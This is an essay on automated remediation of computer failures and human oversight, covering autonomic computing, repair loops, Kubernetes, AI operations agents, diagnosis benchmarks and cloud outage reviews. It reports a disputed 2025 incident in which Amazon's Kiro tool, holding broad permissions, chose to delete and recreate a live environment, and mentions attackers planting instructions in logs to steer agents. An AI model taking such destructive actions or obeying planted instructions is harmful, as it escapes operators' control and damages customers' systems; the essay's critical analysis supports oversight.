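# Oversight when automated remediation outpaces human diagnosis

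## What automated remediation is and where it came from

Automated remediation is the use of software to deal with failures in computer systems without waiting for a person to decide what to do. The software may restart a program, send traffic to another machine, undo a recent change or install a patch. Most large online services rely on it because a program can act within a second, much faster than an engineer who has to wake up and log in. But a system often works again before anyone has found out what went wrong, and there is then little pressure to investigate.

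Suppose an online shop's server leaks memory, meaning that its program keeps requesting memory from the operating system without returning all of it. After about thirty hours the memory would be full and the server would crash. Some years ago an administrator wrote a script that restarts the server at three every morning, which clears the memory, and the shop has run without trouble since. The administrator has left, and nobody who works there now knows about the leak. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) reports that some of the largest US financial companies similarly restarted their Java servers every day to recover leaked memory and other resources.

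Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors, failures and symptoms. A *fault* is a condition that can produce wrong behaviour, here a few lines of code that store every visitor's basket and never delete it. An *error* is the wrong internal state that follows, here memory full of abandoned baskets. A *failure* occurs only when the service customers receive departs from what it should be, such as when the checkout page stops loading. A *symptom* is whatever an observer can see of the error, such as a memory graph that climbs all day. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated operations, uses these terms in the same way and defines an *incident* as a period in which a service fails, or credibly threatens to fail, an agreed standard.

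By these definitions, the shop has a fault all year and an error every day, but no failures or incidents. Companies investigate incidents, and the restart always happens before one can begin, so nobody hears of the leak.

*Remediation* is any action that ends an incident or removes its cause. *Mitigation* is remediation that restores service but may leave the cause in place, and a restart is the standard example. *Diagnosis* means establishing why an incident happened, well enough to predict what would prevent it. Prediction is the hardest part of that definition to satisfy. If the shop's traffic doubles in December, memory fills in fifteen hours instead of thirty, and the server that restarted at three in the morning crashes at six in the evening. To foresee that crash, someone would need to have diagnosed the leak, since knowing only that the restart worked would not be enough.

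The *root cause* is the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted, and there may be several. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release contains a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, the program stalls while it searches for memory to free, and payments slow down. The checkout service then resends its requests, which slows everything further until the payment service misses its target. The alert is a symptom and the release configuration is a root cause, although a root cause need not be the first event in time or the component with the most abnormal readings. A restart reduces the delays for a while, but a *rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, removes the root cause.

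### IBM's autonomic computing

Self-repairing machinery is much older than the idea of making self-repair a general policy for computing. Error-correcting codes go back to about 1950, and mainframes had long checked and regulated themselves. Paul Horn, then head of research at IBM, presented the general policy in 2001, first in a speech in March and then in IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing* in October.

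Horn wanted to address the complexity of computing systems. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. The United States had hundreds of thousands of unfilled computing jobs, and some estimates held that supporting a billion internet users would take more than 200 million people. Horn thought hiring would not have solved the problem anyway, because interconnected systems needed decisions faster than people could make them. He pointed to the telephone network, where automatic switching in the 1920s had let AT&T grow without running out of switchboard operators. Autonomic computing was named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention.

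Horn acknowledged that finding the cause of a breakdown was getting harder, even on a personal computer, where the usual remedy was to "shut down, reboot and see if it helps". Root-cause analysis existed for larger systems, but customers wanted service back, so he wrote that working out what to do now would have to take precedence over working out what had happened. The manifesto ends by defining success as customers thinking about their computers about as often as they think about the beating of their hearts. This is a fair description of comfort, but a peculiar standard for oversight because it makes inattention the goal.

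Two of Horn's researchers, Kephart and Chess, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), turned the manifesto into a research agenda. They divided self-management into four properties:

- **Self-configuration**: components install themselves and fit in with the rest of the system.
- **Self-optimisation**: they keep adjusting their own settings, of which a large database might have hundreds that few people know how to tune.
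- **Self-healing**: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware and software.
- **Self-protection**: it defends itself against attacks, and against spreading failures that self-healing has not caught.

People keep the job of setting policy. They state what they want from the system, and the machinery works out how to get it.

Their main example is an upgrade to an accounting system. Five new modules are installed, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output from three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version. A separate component then reads the logs, uses the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three caused the fault, and sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs it. The shop's script also makes the repair first, but it doesn't then diagnose the fault and send the diagnosis to a person.

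Kephart and Chess also saw a risk in limiting people to setting policy. They expected automation to greatly reduce human error, but also to greatly magnify any mistakes people made in stating their goals. Those mistakes would be hard to trace because a policy affects behaviour only indirectly. For the shop, "keep memory below 85 percent" sounds like a sensible policy, but a nightly restart would satisfy it without fixing whatever is using up the memory.

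### A repair loop on the leaking server

Kephart and Chess modelled the managing software as a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Engineers abbreviate this to MAPE-K, and it remains the standard model of a *repair loop*, which is software that repeatedly watches a system, decides whether something is wrong and, if so, acts on it. *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* briefly describes what each step passes to the next. Suppose the shop now has four servers and replaces its script with such a loop.

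The *Monitor* step collects telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and request traces that a system emits about itself. For the shop, this means a memory reading from each server every ten seconds, along with response times. Most of this data is noise, so the step outputs only a symptom, in this case that memory use on server three has risen for twenty hours without falling and has passed 85 percent.

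*Analyse* compares the symptom with stored knowledge, for instance that servers in this state have crashed within a few hours. It then issues a fairly abstract request for change, such as bringing memory use on server three below 50 percent before the server runs out.

*Plan* receives that request and looks for a way to meet it within the shop's policy, which allows one server at a time to be out of use and forbids cutting off a customer mid-payment. It then produces an ordered list of actions: stop sending new visitors to server three, wait for current payments to finish, restart the program, check that it responds, and send visitors back.

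*Execute* carries out the list, which changes the server. The server's new readings go straight back into the monitor and show whether the repair worked.

All four steps use the *knowledge* store. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), a set of lecture slides, places policies and symptoms in it. In practice, the store also has to hold a map of the system and a history of earlier repairs.

This loop can run on server three every day for years without using any information about the abandoned baskets. The analysis step has to establish that a change is needed, but it doesn't have to find the cause. Self-healing in the full sense of 2003 does include finding the cause. Kephart and Chess also wrote that a component that detects that one of its suppliers is failing "may not attempt a diagnosis" and may simply switch to another.

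### Repair before diagnosis

Three common repairs require little more than a symptom and a rough location. A restart returns a program to its starting state, usually the one its developers understand and have tested best, and it works whether the problem was a leak, a deadlock or a stray value in memory. A failover moves work from a failing machine to a healthy one, so it requires knowing only which machine is failing. A rollback requires an earlier version to return to and a suspicion that the latest change caused the problem.

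Diagnosis takes time because it requires collecting evidence. Kephart and Chess wrote that serious customer problems could occupy teams of programmers for several weeks, and that some disappeared before anyone had explained them. Even a diagnosis may not help during a failure, since up to 80 percent of the bugs that appear in production have no fix available at that time, according to Candea and colleagues.

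Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built a programme on this asymmetry and named it recovery-oriented computing. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), argued that hardware faults, software bugs and operator mistakes are facts to cope with, since decades of work had failed to remove them. His argument rests on the usual formula for availability, the share of time for which a system works:

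A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A server that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 99.9 percent of the time. Its owner can reach 99.99 percent either by extending the time between failures to 10,000 hours or by cutting the repair to six minutes. Fox thought faster repair was more practical and also easier to verify, because anyone can time a repair but nobody can watch a disk for the 120 years its maker promises. Users may also prefer it. eBay had a 280-minute outage in April 2002, and Fox pointed out that one six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year without making the news.

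Downtime consists of the time to detect a failure, the time to diagnose it and the time to recover. Diagnosis is often the longest part, and a restart can skip it, so it is an obvious target for anyone trying to reduce downtime. The formula alone gives no reason to find out why a system failed, though Fox did not propose to give up on causes, and his programme included a tool for locating faulty components. The formula also takes the time between failures as given. That assumption is weaker than it looks, because if repair becomes so easy that nobody removes faults any more, faults accumulate and failures come more often.

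Two years later, Candea and colleagues, including Fox, showed how far repair time could fall. They took an auction site modeled on eBay and rebuilt it from small components. They moved the data worth keeping, such as accounts, bids and customers' sessions, into separate stores, so that any component could restart while the rest kept running. This partial restart is a *microreboot*. They then broke the site on purpose with deadlocks, leaks and corrupted data while 500 simulated customers used it.

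Individual components recovered in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and a group of five that had to restart together took 0.8 seconds. Restarting the whole application took 7.7 seconds, and restarting the server process took 19.1 seconds. In a run with three faults, on average, each process restart caused 3,917 failed requests and each microreboot caused 78.

The software that chose what to restart used crude evidence. Whenever a web page failed, it gave a point to every component involved in producing the page, and it restarted any component that had enough points. If failures continued, it restarted larger and larger pieces, up to the operating system, and then called a person. It was wrong fairly often. But fifty microreboots caused about as many failed requests as one process restart, so 49 out of 50 alarms could be false and customers would still be no worse off than with a process restart. Restarting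 on a guess was also better than diagnosing the problem first. When the team broke the busiest component and waited, 102 requests failed in the first second, more than an average microreboot caused in total.

One of their experiments is almost exactly the shop's problem. The team planted leaks in two components and didn't tell the repair software which ones. When free memory ran low, the software restarted components one after another until enough memory came back, and it recorded how much each had released. The next time, it started with the component that had released the most. Over half an hour, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 with full restarts. After a single round, the software also had, as a by-product of the repair, a ranked list with the leaking components at the top. That list is a good part of a diagnosis, but it is useful only if a developer reads it.

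These are laboratory results, and they hold for software designed to be restarted. The companies the team approached would not share their applications, and the team chose which faults to test on the advice of people in industry because it could find no systematic study of faults in production systems of this kind. Where a fault had put plausible but wrong values into the data, for instance by swapping two users' identities, a restart got the site serving customers again, but a person still had to correct the database by hand.

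### Kubernetes and declared state

Programmers had to restructure their applications to use microreboots. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across clusters of machines, built automatic repair into the platform that applications run on. Its users package each program, along with what it needs to run, in a *container* and specify the state they want, such as three copies of the shop's server running a particular version.

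Programs known as controllers then compare the declared state with the actual one and act on any difference. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* likens them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room to the set temperature. If the declaration calls for three copies and one dies, a controller creates another. Kubernetes also restarts failed containers and moves work to other machines when one drops out of the cluster. Engineers call this continual correction *reconciliation*.

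A controller compares the declared state with the actual state and acts on any difference, whatever caused it, just as a thermostat works whether or not somebody has left a window open. O'Reilly's *Health Probe*, a chapter of a Kubernetes handbook, warns that the system restarts a container "without fixing the underlying issue". The handbook therefore distinguishes two health checks. Kubernetes restarts a container that fails a liveness check, but one that fails a readiness check, perhaps because it is still starting up or is overloaded, keeps running and stops receiving requests for a while.

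At the shop, Kubernetes would make the three o'clock script unnecessary. If the container had a memory limit, the system would kill the leaking program whenever it reached that limit and start a fresh copy, at any time of year. The script was at least evidence that somebody had once noticed a problem, whereas reconciliation can keep restarting the program without anyone ever noticing one.

### Oversight and authority

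Oversight of a repair loop consists of three abilities, and a company can have any of them without the others. The first is to *understand* a repair, which means being able to say why the loop acted, whether the action addressed the cause and what the loop will do next time. The second is to *stop* a repair, either before the loop acts or before the repair does harm. The third is to *reconstruct* a repair afterwards, so that someone who wasn't there can work out what the loop did, on what evidence and with what result.

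The shop's staff can stop the nightly restart by deleting one line from a schedule, and they can reconstruct what happened from a log that shows a restart at three each morning, but they cannot understand it. A microreboot's designers understand it very well and can read about it later, but it takes half a second, so nobody can step in, and the only way to stop it is to forbid it in advance. Under reconciliation, an engineer who shuts down one of three copies by hand will soon find a new copy in its place, and has to change the declaration instead. Understanding also fades with disuse, as Brown and Patterson noted in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002), because automation removes people's daily contact with the system and then leaves them the most obscure problems.

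How much oversight a loop needs depends on what it may do without human approval. Kephart and Chess expected automation to start by collecting information, then advise, and finally act. Zhao and colleagues define a finer scale of *authority levels*, which classifies a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. Tools that only score or rank the data they receive are below the scale, at L0.

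| Authority level | What the system may do | What people do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: advise | Retrieve evidence, explain, recommend | Choose and carry out every action | Suggests a restart |
| L2: investigate read-only | Choose and run its own queries | Approve the conclusions and make every change | Traces the leak to the stored baskets |
| L3: act under supervision | Prepare or carry out a specific approved action | Authorise each change | Prepares a rollback and waits for a yes |
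| L4: act alone within set bounds | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions from an approved list | Set the policy and review exceptions | Restarts one server at a time, up to a daily limit |

Machine-learning tools for operations mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending solutions, according to Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), and AI agents built on language models are now moving up the scale. But a tool's authority to act does not depend on its intelligence. The shop's script cannot investigate anything, yet it acts alone every night. It therefore has the freedom of L4 without any of the safeguards that Zhao and colleagues require at that level, such as a trial on a small part of the system, a check on the result and a switch to turn off the automation. An L2 tool that had traced the leak to the abandoned baskets would provide far more information about the server,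 but would not have permission to restart it.

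## How AI agents diagnose and repair incidents

An AI agent for operations is a language model connected to tools that let it query a system's telemetry and, where a company permits it, change the system. Unlike a conventional repair loop, which follows the same steps every time, an agent chooses each query based on the last answer and can stop, call a person or act at any point. Zhao and colleagues call a system agentic if it has at least two of four features: an explicit goal, a memory of the investigation so far, a choice of what to look at next, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence.

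### One incident at the shop

Suppose the online shop puts an agent in charge of its four leaking servers. In December, their memory fills in fifteen hours, so the nightly restart is no longer enough.

Just after six in the evening, alerts go off because checkouts are failing. A fault in one component can set off alerts in every component that depends on it, so the agent has to work out which alerts belong to the same incident. If it gets this wrong, it may treat one incident as several and send each to a different team.

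The agent then checks which servers are failing, how their memory use has changed over the past week, how much traffic they get and what anyone has changed recently. It finds that all four servers are almost out of memory, that traffic is twice last month's, and that the developers released new code for product photos yesterday afternoon. An agent can run such queries in parallel and read logs without tiring, but it cannot deduce a measurement that nobody recorded. Well-instrumented components also tend to look like the cause because they produce more evidence. Broad queries can return thousands of lines that hide the decisive one, and an attacker may plant instructions in the logs to steer the agent.

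Three explanations fit what the agent knows. The shop may have too few servers for December, yesterday's release may leak memory, or heavier traffic may have exposed an old leak. To tell them apart, the agent needs data that would differ depending on which is true. If the shop were only short of servers, memory use would fall after midnight as visitors left, but it stays level until the restart at three. If yesterday's release were to blame, memory use would have grown more slowly per visitor last week, but it grew just as fast, which leaves the old leak. An agent can easily go wrong here by settling on an early explanation, which then shapes every later query.

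The agent proposes to restart the servers one at a time, repeat this every twelve hours, and send a developer a ticket about the abandoned baskets. A good proposal specifies the exact operation, its target, the conditions that must hold beforehand and, where possible, a way to undo it. Outdated information can make a proposal dangerous. If the shop's runbook, its written procedure for restarts, dates from when a separate database held the baskets, it will describe a restart as harmless, but a restart tonight would empty the basket of every customer on the server. The engineer on call may approve the plan anyway because it reads well.

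The agent's commands to the servers should go through a broker, a program that checks each one against the agent's permissions and records it. Even a permitted command can do harm. For example, restarting one server sends its visitors to the other three, whose memory is already nearly full.

Finally, the agent has to check the service has recovered. A restart command that returns "success" shows only that the restart ran. Recovery means that customers can pay again and the backlog of delayed orders has cleared.

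### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

Suppose instead that the agent had blamed yesterday's release and rolled it back. Installing the older version restarts the program on each server, which empties the memory, so checkouts succeed again and the recovery check passes. The agent reports that the product photos were the cause, but the shop goes down again at six the next evening.

If the agent had diagnosed a shortage of servers and added four more, the result would have looked even better. Each server would have received half as many visitors, so its memory would have taken thirty hours to fill, and the nightly restart would have cleared it before it filled. The shop would have kept running, but the company would have paid for twice as many servers and still not known about the leak.

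All three repairs pass the same recovery check within minutes. A recovery check tests whether a repair worked, but it gives little evidence about whether the diagnosis was right unless the same repair would have failed under a rival diagnosis.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude mistaking a result of an outage for its cause. The servers that run Claude cache intermediate results for each conversation so that they need not reprocess the whole text for every new word. When they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts, and the number of requests on the graph roughly doubles just as errors appear. Palcuie's reliability team sees this kind of outage often. Whenever he asked Claude to explain such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times.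 A note in its standing instructions fixed this case, but he expected Claude to mistake correlation for causation in others. Extra servers might well have handled the reprocessing, in which case the errors would have stopped and nobody would have looked at the cache.

### Scores on diagnosis and repair

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often agents restore service despite a wrong diagnosis. Most of the tests they list could not measure this because they end once the agent has made its diagnosis.

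OpenRCA 2.0 gives agents recorded telemetry from 500 failures that researchers caused on purpose, and it scores each step of the causal chain as well as the final answer. Agents named the correct service in 76.0 percent of cases. The share fell to 61.5 percent when they also had to give a valid causal path, and to 20.7 percent when they had to find the complete set of root causes. If the cases that met the causal path requirement are a subset of those with the correct service, as they appear to be, about a fifth of the answers that named the right service had a faulty or missing explanation. Naming the right service is often enough for a restart or a failover, so agents with these scores would probably restore service on a wrong or partial diagnosis fairly often. However, the test did not include any repairs, so the true rate could be well above or below a fifth.

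ORCA-bench tests agents under conditions closer to an engineer's on-call shift, with 1,079 tasks on a live system and access to telemetry and source code. Agents named causes that did not exist in up to 40 percent of cases, and access to the source code changed every score. All the tasks run on a single test system, which limits how far the results apply to other companies' software.

The best reported score on the original OpenRCA, from 2025, was 11.34 percent across 335 failures. That figure is out of date, but newer tests use different cases and scoring, so the difference between their scores and this one does not measure progress.

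Tests of repair are less developed. In one study, language models wrote scripts for Ansible, a tool that configures servers, and researchers checked whether the scripts worked. But a working script can still be the wrong one to run on a live system. AIOpsLab goes further by letting an agent act on running applications with injected faults, from detection to mitigation. An environment like this could score diagnosis and recovery separately for each incident, which is necessary to measure how often agents fix a problem they misdiagnosed.

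It is hard to say whether these scores overstate or understate agents' ability. Stronger models have come out since Zhao and colleagues stopped searching the literature in August 2026, but injected faults are usually simpler than real ones. Benchmarks commonly assume one fault and a known list of possible causes, while a production incident may involve several interacting faults or a supplier whose systems nobody can inspect.

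Following written procedures seems to help agents locate faults. Flow-of-Action, an agent that follows a company's written procedures, located 64.01 percent of faults in its developers' tests, compared with 35.50 percent for an agent that chose its own steps. Much of agents' advantage over simpler assistants also seems to come from the evidence they gather. In production comparisons that Zhao and colleagues cite, agents had a much smaller lead when both were given the same evidence.

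### The audit of 22 systems

Benchmarks are only one kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting in which someone obtained it:

| Grade | Setting | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal without a test | The design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | The system is more accurate than its rivals on those cases |
| E2 | A replay of past production incidents | It copes with a realistic mix of cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
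| E3 | A deployment or user study | People use it, whether or not outcomes improve |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | It changes recovery and side effects by a measured amount |

A grade applies only to the part that was tested. If a company runs a data collector in production but has tested the later diagnosis step only on past incidents, the diagnosis stays at E2.

The survey audits 22 systems that use language models and classifies each by what it did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only advise (L1), six investigate with read-only access (L2), none act under supervision (L3), and two act alone within set limits (L4). Twelve have E3 evidence, but mostly for advice or investigation. Neither of the two that act alone has a controlled production result.

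Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to on-call engineers. The evidence for it is a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can roll back its own changes under stated assumptions, but its developers have tested it only on benchmarks.

The more authority an agent has to act, the less evidence there is about its performance, because actions are harder to test than advice. Researchers can test advice safely by replaying old incidents, but they have to carry out an action to test it, because a replay cannot show what would have happened if the agent had restarted a different server. A trial on a live system exposes customers to the errors that researchers want to count. Serious incidents are also rare and differ from one another, so even a company willing to run such a trial could wait a long time for enough comparable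 cases.

Narya, which predates language-model agents, avoided most of these difficulties by taking only a few kinds of action. It has the only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found. It predicts failures that would interrupt virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, and takes preventive action from a short fixed list. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and compared outcomes over fifteen months. They could do this because Narya chose repeatedly among the same few actions and software could measure each outcome automatically. The result is good evidence for Narya but not for an agent that can run any command, since the short list made the actions safe and the measurement possible.

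Engineers have also long used ordinary scripts to investigate incidents in production. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which engineers turn their debugging procedures into programs. An alert starts the matching program, which queries the data and may call the programs of other services that the failing one depends on. More than 300 teams have written over 2,000 of these programs, which run 50,000 analyses a day. *DrP* reports that the system cut the average time to resolve an incident by 20 percent, and by over 80 percent for some teams. These programs don't need a language model to choose the next query, so if an agent only matches these savings, they may come from faster evidence-gathering.

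### Agents on call in 2026

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate incident tickets. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, when a model's answers had begun to stall midway. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, the agent had posted a brief that covered the likely cause, the effect on customers, the hypotheses it had rejected and a recommended next step. Each claim linked to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the brief and replied with one sentence.

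The agent's brief attributed the stalls to either a production bug or capacity scaling. Those call for different repairs, so the engineer still had to decide whether to escalate the problem or fix the bug. The agent had narrowed the search considerably, but its brief did not predict which repair would prevent the incident, as a diagnosis must.

The agent did better on an alarm a week earlier. Errors on a new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model, the same explanation that Claude kept giving Palcuie. The agent matched every error to a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 percent came from two isolated groups of servers. It concluded that the groups had uneven quotas, and this finding exposed a bug in another team's software. Somarouthu, who helps run the product, chose both examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does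 it.

The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that fits the ticket. When a decision is ambiguous, it asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if they disagree. Reads make up 96.9 percent of its tool calls, and its access to AWS accounts is read-only. That percentage is a better measure of the agent's work than of its risk, because a single bad write can take a system down.

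At the QCon London conference in March 2026, Palcuie asked himself whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents and answered no, pointing out that his team was still hiring. He expected that answer to change. But he had already begun to consult Claude before checking his own dashboards, because he considered it superhuman at gathering evidence.

Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when errors rose on one of the Claude models. Claude traced them to code that processes images, then noticed that every failing request it examined contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created with the same email template, most of which had been dormant since December 28. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report about the image code and stopped there. The bug was real, but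 fixing it would not have told him why the errors appeared that night.

Palcuie treats the root causes Claude announces as a list of possible causes. If one of them is a recent release and rollbacks are easy, however, he advises rolling back at once and watching whether the errors fall. This is quick and usually sensible, but the shop's agent drew the wrong conclusion from the same kind of rollback. The only protection against that mistake is for someone to keep investigating after the errors stop.

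Claude also drafts postmortems, the written reviews that follow incidents, for Palcuie's team. He finds the drafts about 80 percent right and very readable, but too quick to settle on a single cause. Claude doesn't know, for example, why nobody ever tested the backup database. Palcuie has seen unreviewed drafts spread through a company and replace the true account. His team therefore has Claude mark whatever it is unsure of, and treats a draft as unofficial until a person has resolved every mark.

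He is less sure what to do about learning. An engineer who approves a rollback that Claude suggested may learn nothing from it, and junior engineers lose the easy incidents they used to train on. Google's *AI in SRE* argues in effect that trying to preserve manual skills that cannot scale is counterproductive, and that people should design the guardrails instead.

Anthropic gives Claude a larger role in handling failures of its build and test system, where mistakes are less likely to reach customers. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recalls that a colleague wrote to him at ten one night because about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. He asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone switched on a feature flag (a setting that turns a piece of code on or off). The engineer used to need about an hour to investigate and fix such a problem.

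### What AWS and Microsoft let their agents do

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an operations agent called AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. It can start an investigation from an alarm or ticket with nobody present, search telemetry, code and deployment records, and post its findings. To change infrastructure, the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps to reverse it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves. The agent then checks that the action is safe to apply, carries it out and confirms that the problem is gone. This is L3, the level at which the audit found no systems.

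The agent's power to make changes is recent. In earlier guidance, AWS advised customers to grant it only read permissions. On June 23, the company created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a standard set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations". According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses before such an action and resumes only after it receives a decision to approve or reject it. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a user's account of trying the feature, describes the permissions as rather broad but quotes AWS's explanation that they are an upper limit. Each approval allows only the specific operation that the person approved.

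Approval can also come later in the process. AWS has published a design in which the agent's repair plan goes to Kiro, which reads files, writes code and runs commands without human input. Kiro then proposes the code change in a pull request, which a person must approve before deployment.

An approver still has to judge whether the agent found the right cause. AWS gives seven examples of repairs its agent might recommend for particular causes. Two roll back a change, one adds a validation step, and four raise a limit or add capacity. Those last four can end an incident even if a shortage didn't cause it.

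Microsoft gives its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent more freedom. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent proposes an action and waits in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft adds that the agent can run anything a person could run through Azure's command-line tool, although a customer's permissions limit which resources it can reach. Its list of possible actions could be far longer than Narya's.

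Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for test systems, routine health checks and cost reports. It suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous wherever people consistently approve what the agent proposes. But consistent approval is weak evidence that the agent's diagnoses are correct. At the shop, an engineer could approve a restart every day for a month, see it work every time, and then let the agent restart without approval, which would keep the leak hidden.

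Newer companies go further in their marketing. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird AI has introduced an agent that acts as incident commander and brings in people when their judgement is needed. In an interview at an industry event, the company's president argued for the product by saying that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day. That volume helps explain the demand for such a product but is weaker evidence that it works.

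### The interruption linked to Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a system used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers allowed Amazon's AI tool Kiro to make certain changes, according to four people cited by the Financial Times in February 2026. Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Several Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

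Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the interruption was brief, affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon told the Financial Times, as The Decoder also reports, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

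The two accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Excessive permissions let a bad change reach a live system, and the tool selected deletion as the change. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show how often a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Deleting and recreating it is a very large restart, and like smaller restarts, it can be done without diagnosing the fault.

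Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, but the role of AI remained in dispute. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported in March that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the staff meeting about the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

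## Repairs based on a wrong picture of the system

Repair software acts on a record of the system, and when that record is wrong, a repair can go exactly as designed and still do harm. If the online shop's card payment provider slows down, server three may stop responding while it waits for an answer. A loop that restarts server three is then repairing the wrong component, and every customer on that server loses their basket without the slowdown being fixed. A loop can also act on stale information. It might restart server three because of a reading from ten minutes ago, although an engineer has since moved all of server four's visitors there. And if the program that sends the memory readings crashes, a loop that treats missing data as a fault will restart a server that was working well.

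Large cloud companies have had outages of all these kinds, and some of their published reviews cover the events almost minute by minute.

### A date bug that looked like broken hardware

On leap day 2012, Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, treated a calendar error as a server failure. According to Microsoft's root cause analysis, the service ran customers' virtual machines on clusters of about 1,000 servers, each managed by a program called the fabric controller. If the controller determined that a server had failed, it recreated that server's virtual machines on healthy servers, which Microsoft called "service healing". The controller got its information from two other programs, a guest agent inside each virtual machine and a host agent on each server that listened for the guest agents.

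When a new virtual machine started, its guest agent first created a certificate so that the host agent could send it encrypted passwords and keys. The certificate was valid for a year, and the guest agent calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year. On February 29, 2012, this produced February 29, 2013, a date that does not exist. The guest agent could not create the certificate, so it shut down before contacting the host agent.

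The host agent waited 25 minutes, reset the virtual machine's operating system, restarted it and waited again. After three timeouts in a row on a machine that had not yet run any customer's code, it reported that the server's hardware was faulty. This rule made some sense, because a customer's program could not have caused the failure and a guest agent with a software problem would normally have reported an error. But in this case the software problem stopped the guest agent before it could report one.

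The controller then set the server aside for a person to investigate and moved its virtual machines elsewhere. Each one started there as a new machine, so it needed a new certificate and hit the same bug. After three more timeouts, the second server looked broken too. Healing also broke working machines, because a machine with an old, valid certificate was safe until the controller recreated it.

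Moving a machine was a good test of the diagnosis. If the first server's hardware had been at fault, the machine would have started normally on the second. Its failure to start there was strong evidence against a hardware fault, but the controller counted the second server as broken too.

Microsoft had given the controller a threshold for cases like this. Once enough servers in a cluster were awaiting investigation, the controller stopped healing and software updates throughout the cluster. The bug took effect at 4:00 pm Pacific time on February 28, which was midnight in UTC, the time the servers used. Many clusters were in the middle of an update that triggered it immediately, and they reached the threshold at 5:15, exactly three timeouts later. The resulting alarms alerted engineers, who found the bug at 6:38. At 6:55 they stopped customers worldwide from deploying, changing or scaling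 their applications, which Microsoft had never done before. Applications that were already running mostly stayed up, some with reduced capacity.

The threshold limited the damage, but for 75 minutes the only sign of a software bug was a lack of response. Microsoft later listed this delay as a separate flaw and planned to make such errors visible immediately.

Engineers had a repaired guest agent ready by 11:20 that night and began sending it to all clusters soon after 2:11 am. Seven clusters had only just started the update and held a mixture of old and new software, so for these the engineers combined the repaired guest agent with the older host agent. They tried the combination on one server and saw its virtual machines start. Updates normally went out in stages over many hours, but the engineers were confident enough to install this one on every server at once, which Microsoft called a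 "blast" update.

The package's networking component was written for the newer host agent and was incompatible with the older one. At 2:47 am every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. The test on one server had not checked the network. Some of the disconnected machines ran login and messaging services that applications in other clusters relied on, so those applications failed too. Microsoft sent out a corrected package at 5:40, again to all servers at once, and the clusters were largely working by 8:00. Staff spent the rest of the day restoring damaged servers by hand, and Microsoft declared everything healthy at 2:15 am on March 1, about 34 hours after the bug first caused failures.

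By the time of the blast update, the engineers had diagnosed the problem correctly, but they were wrong about the repair because they did not know what was in their own package. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the file engineers install will do only what they intend.

### Restarting servers that could not reach a database

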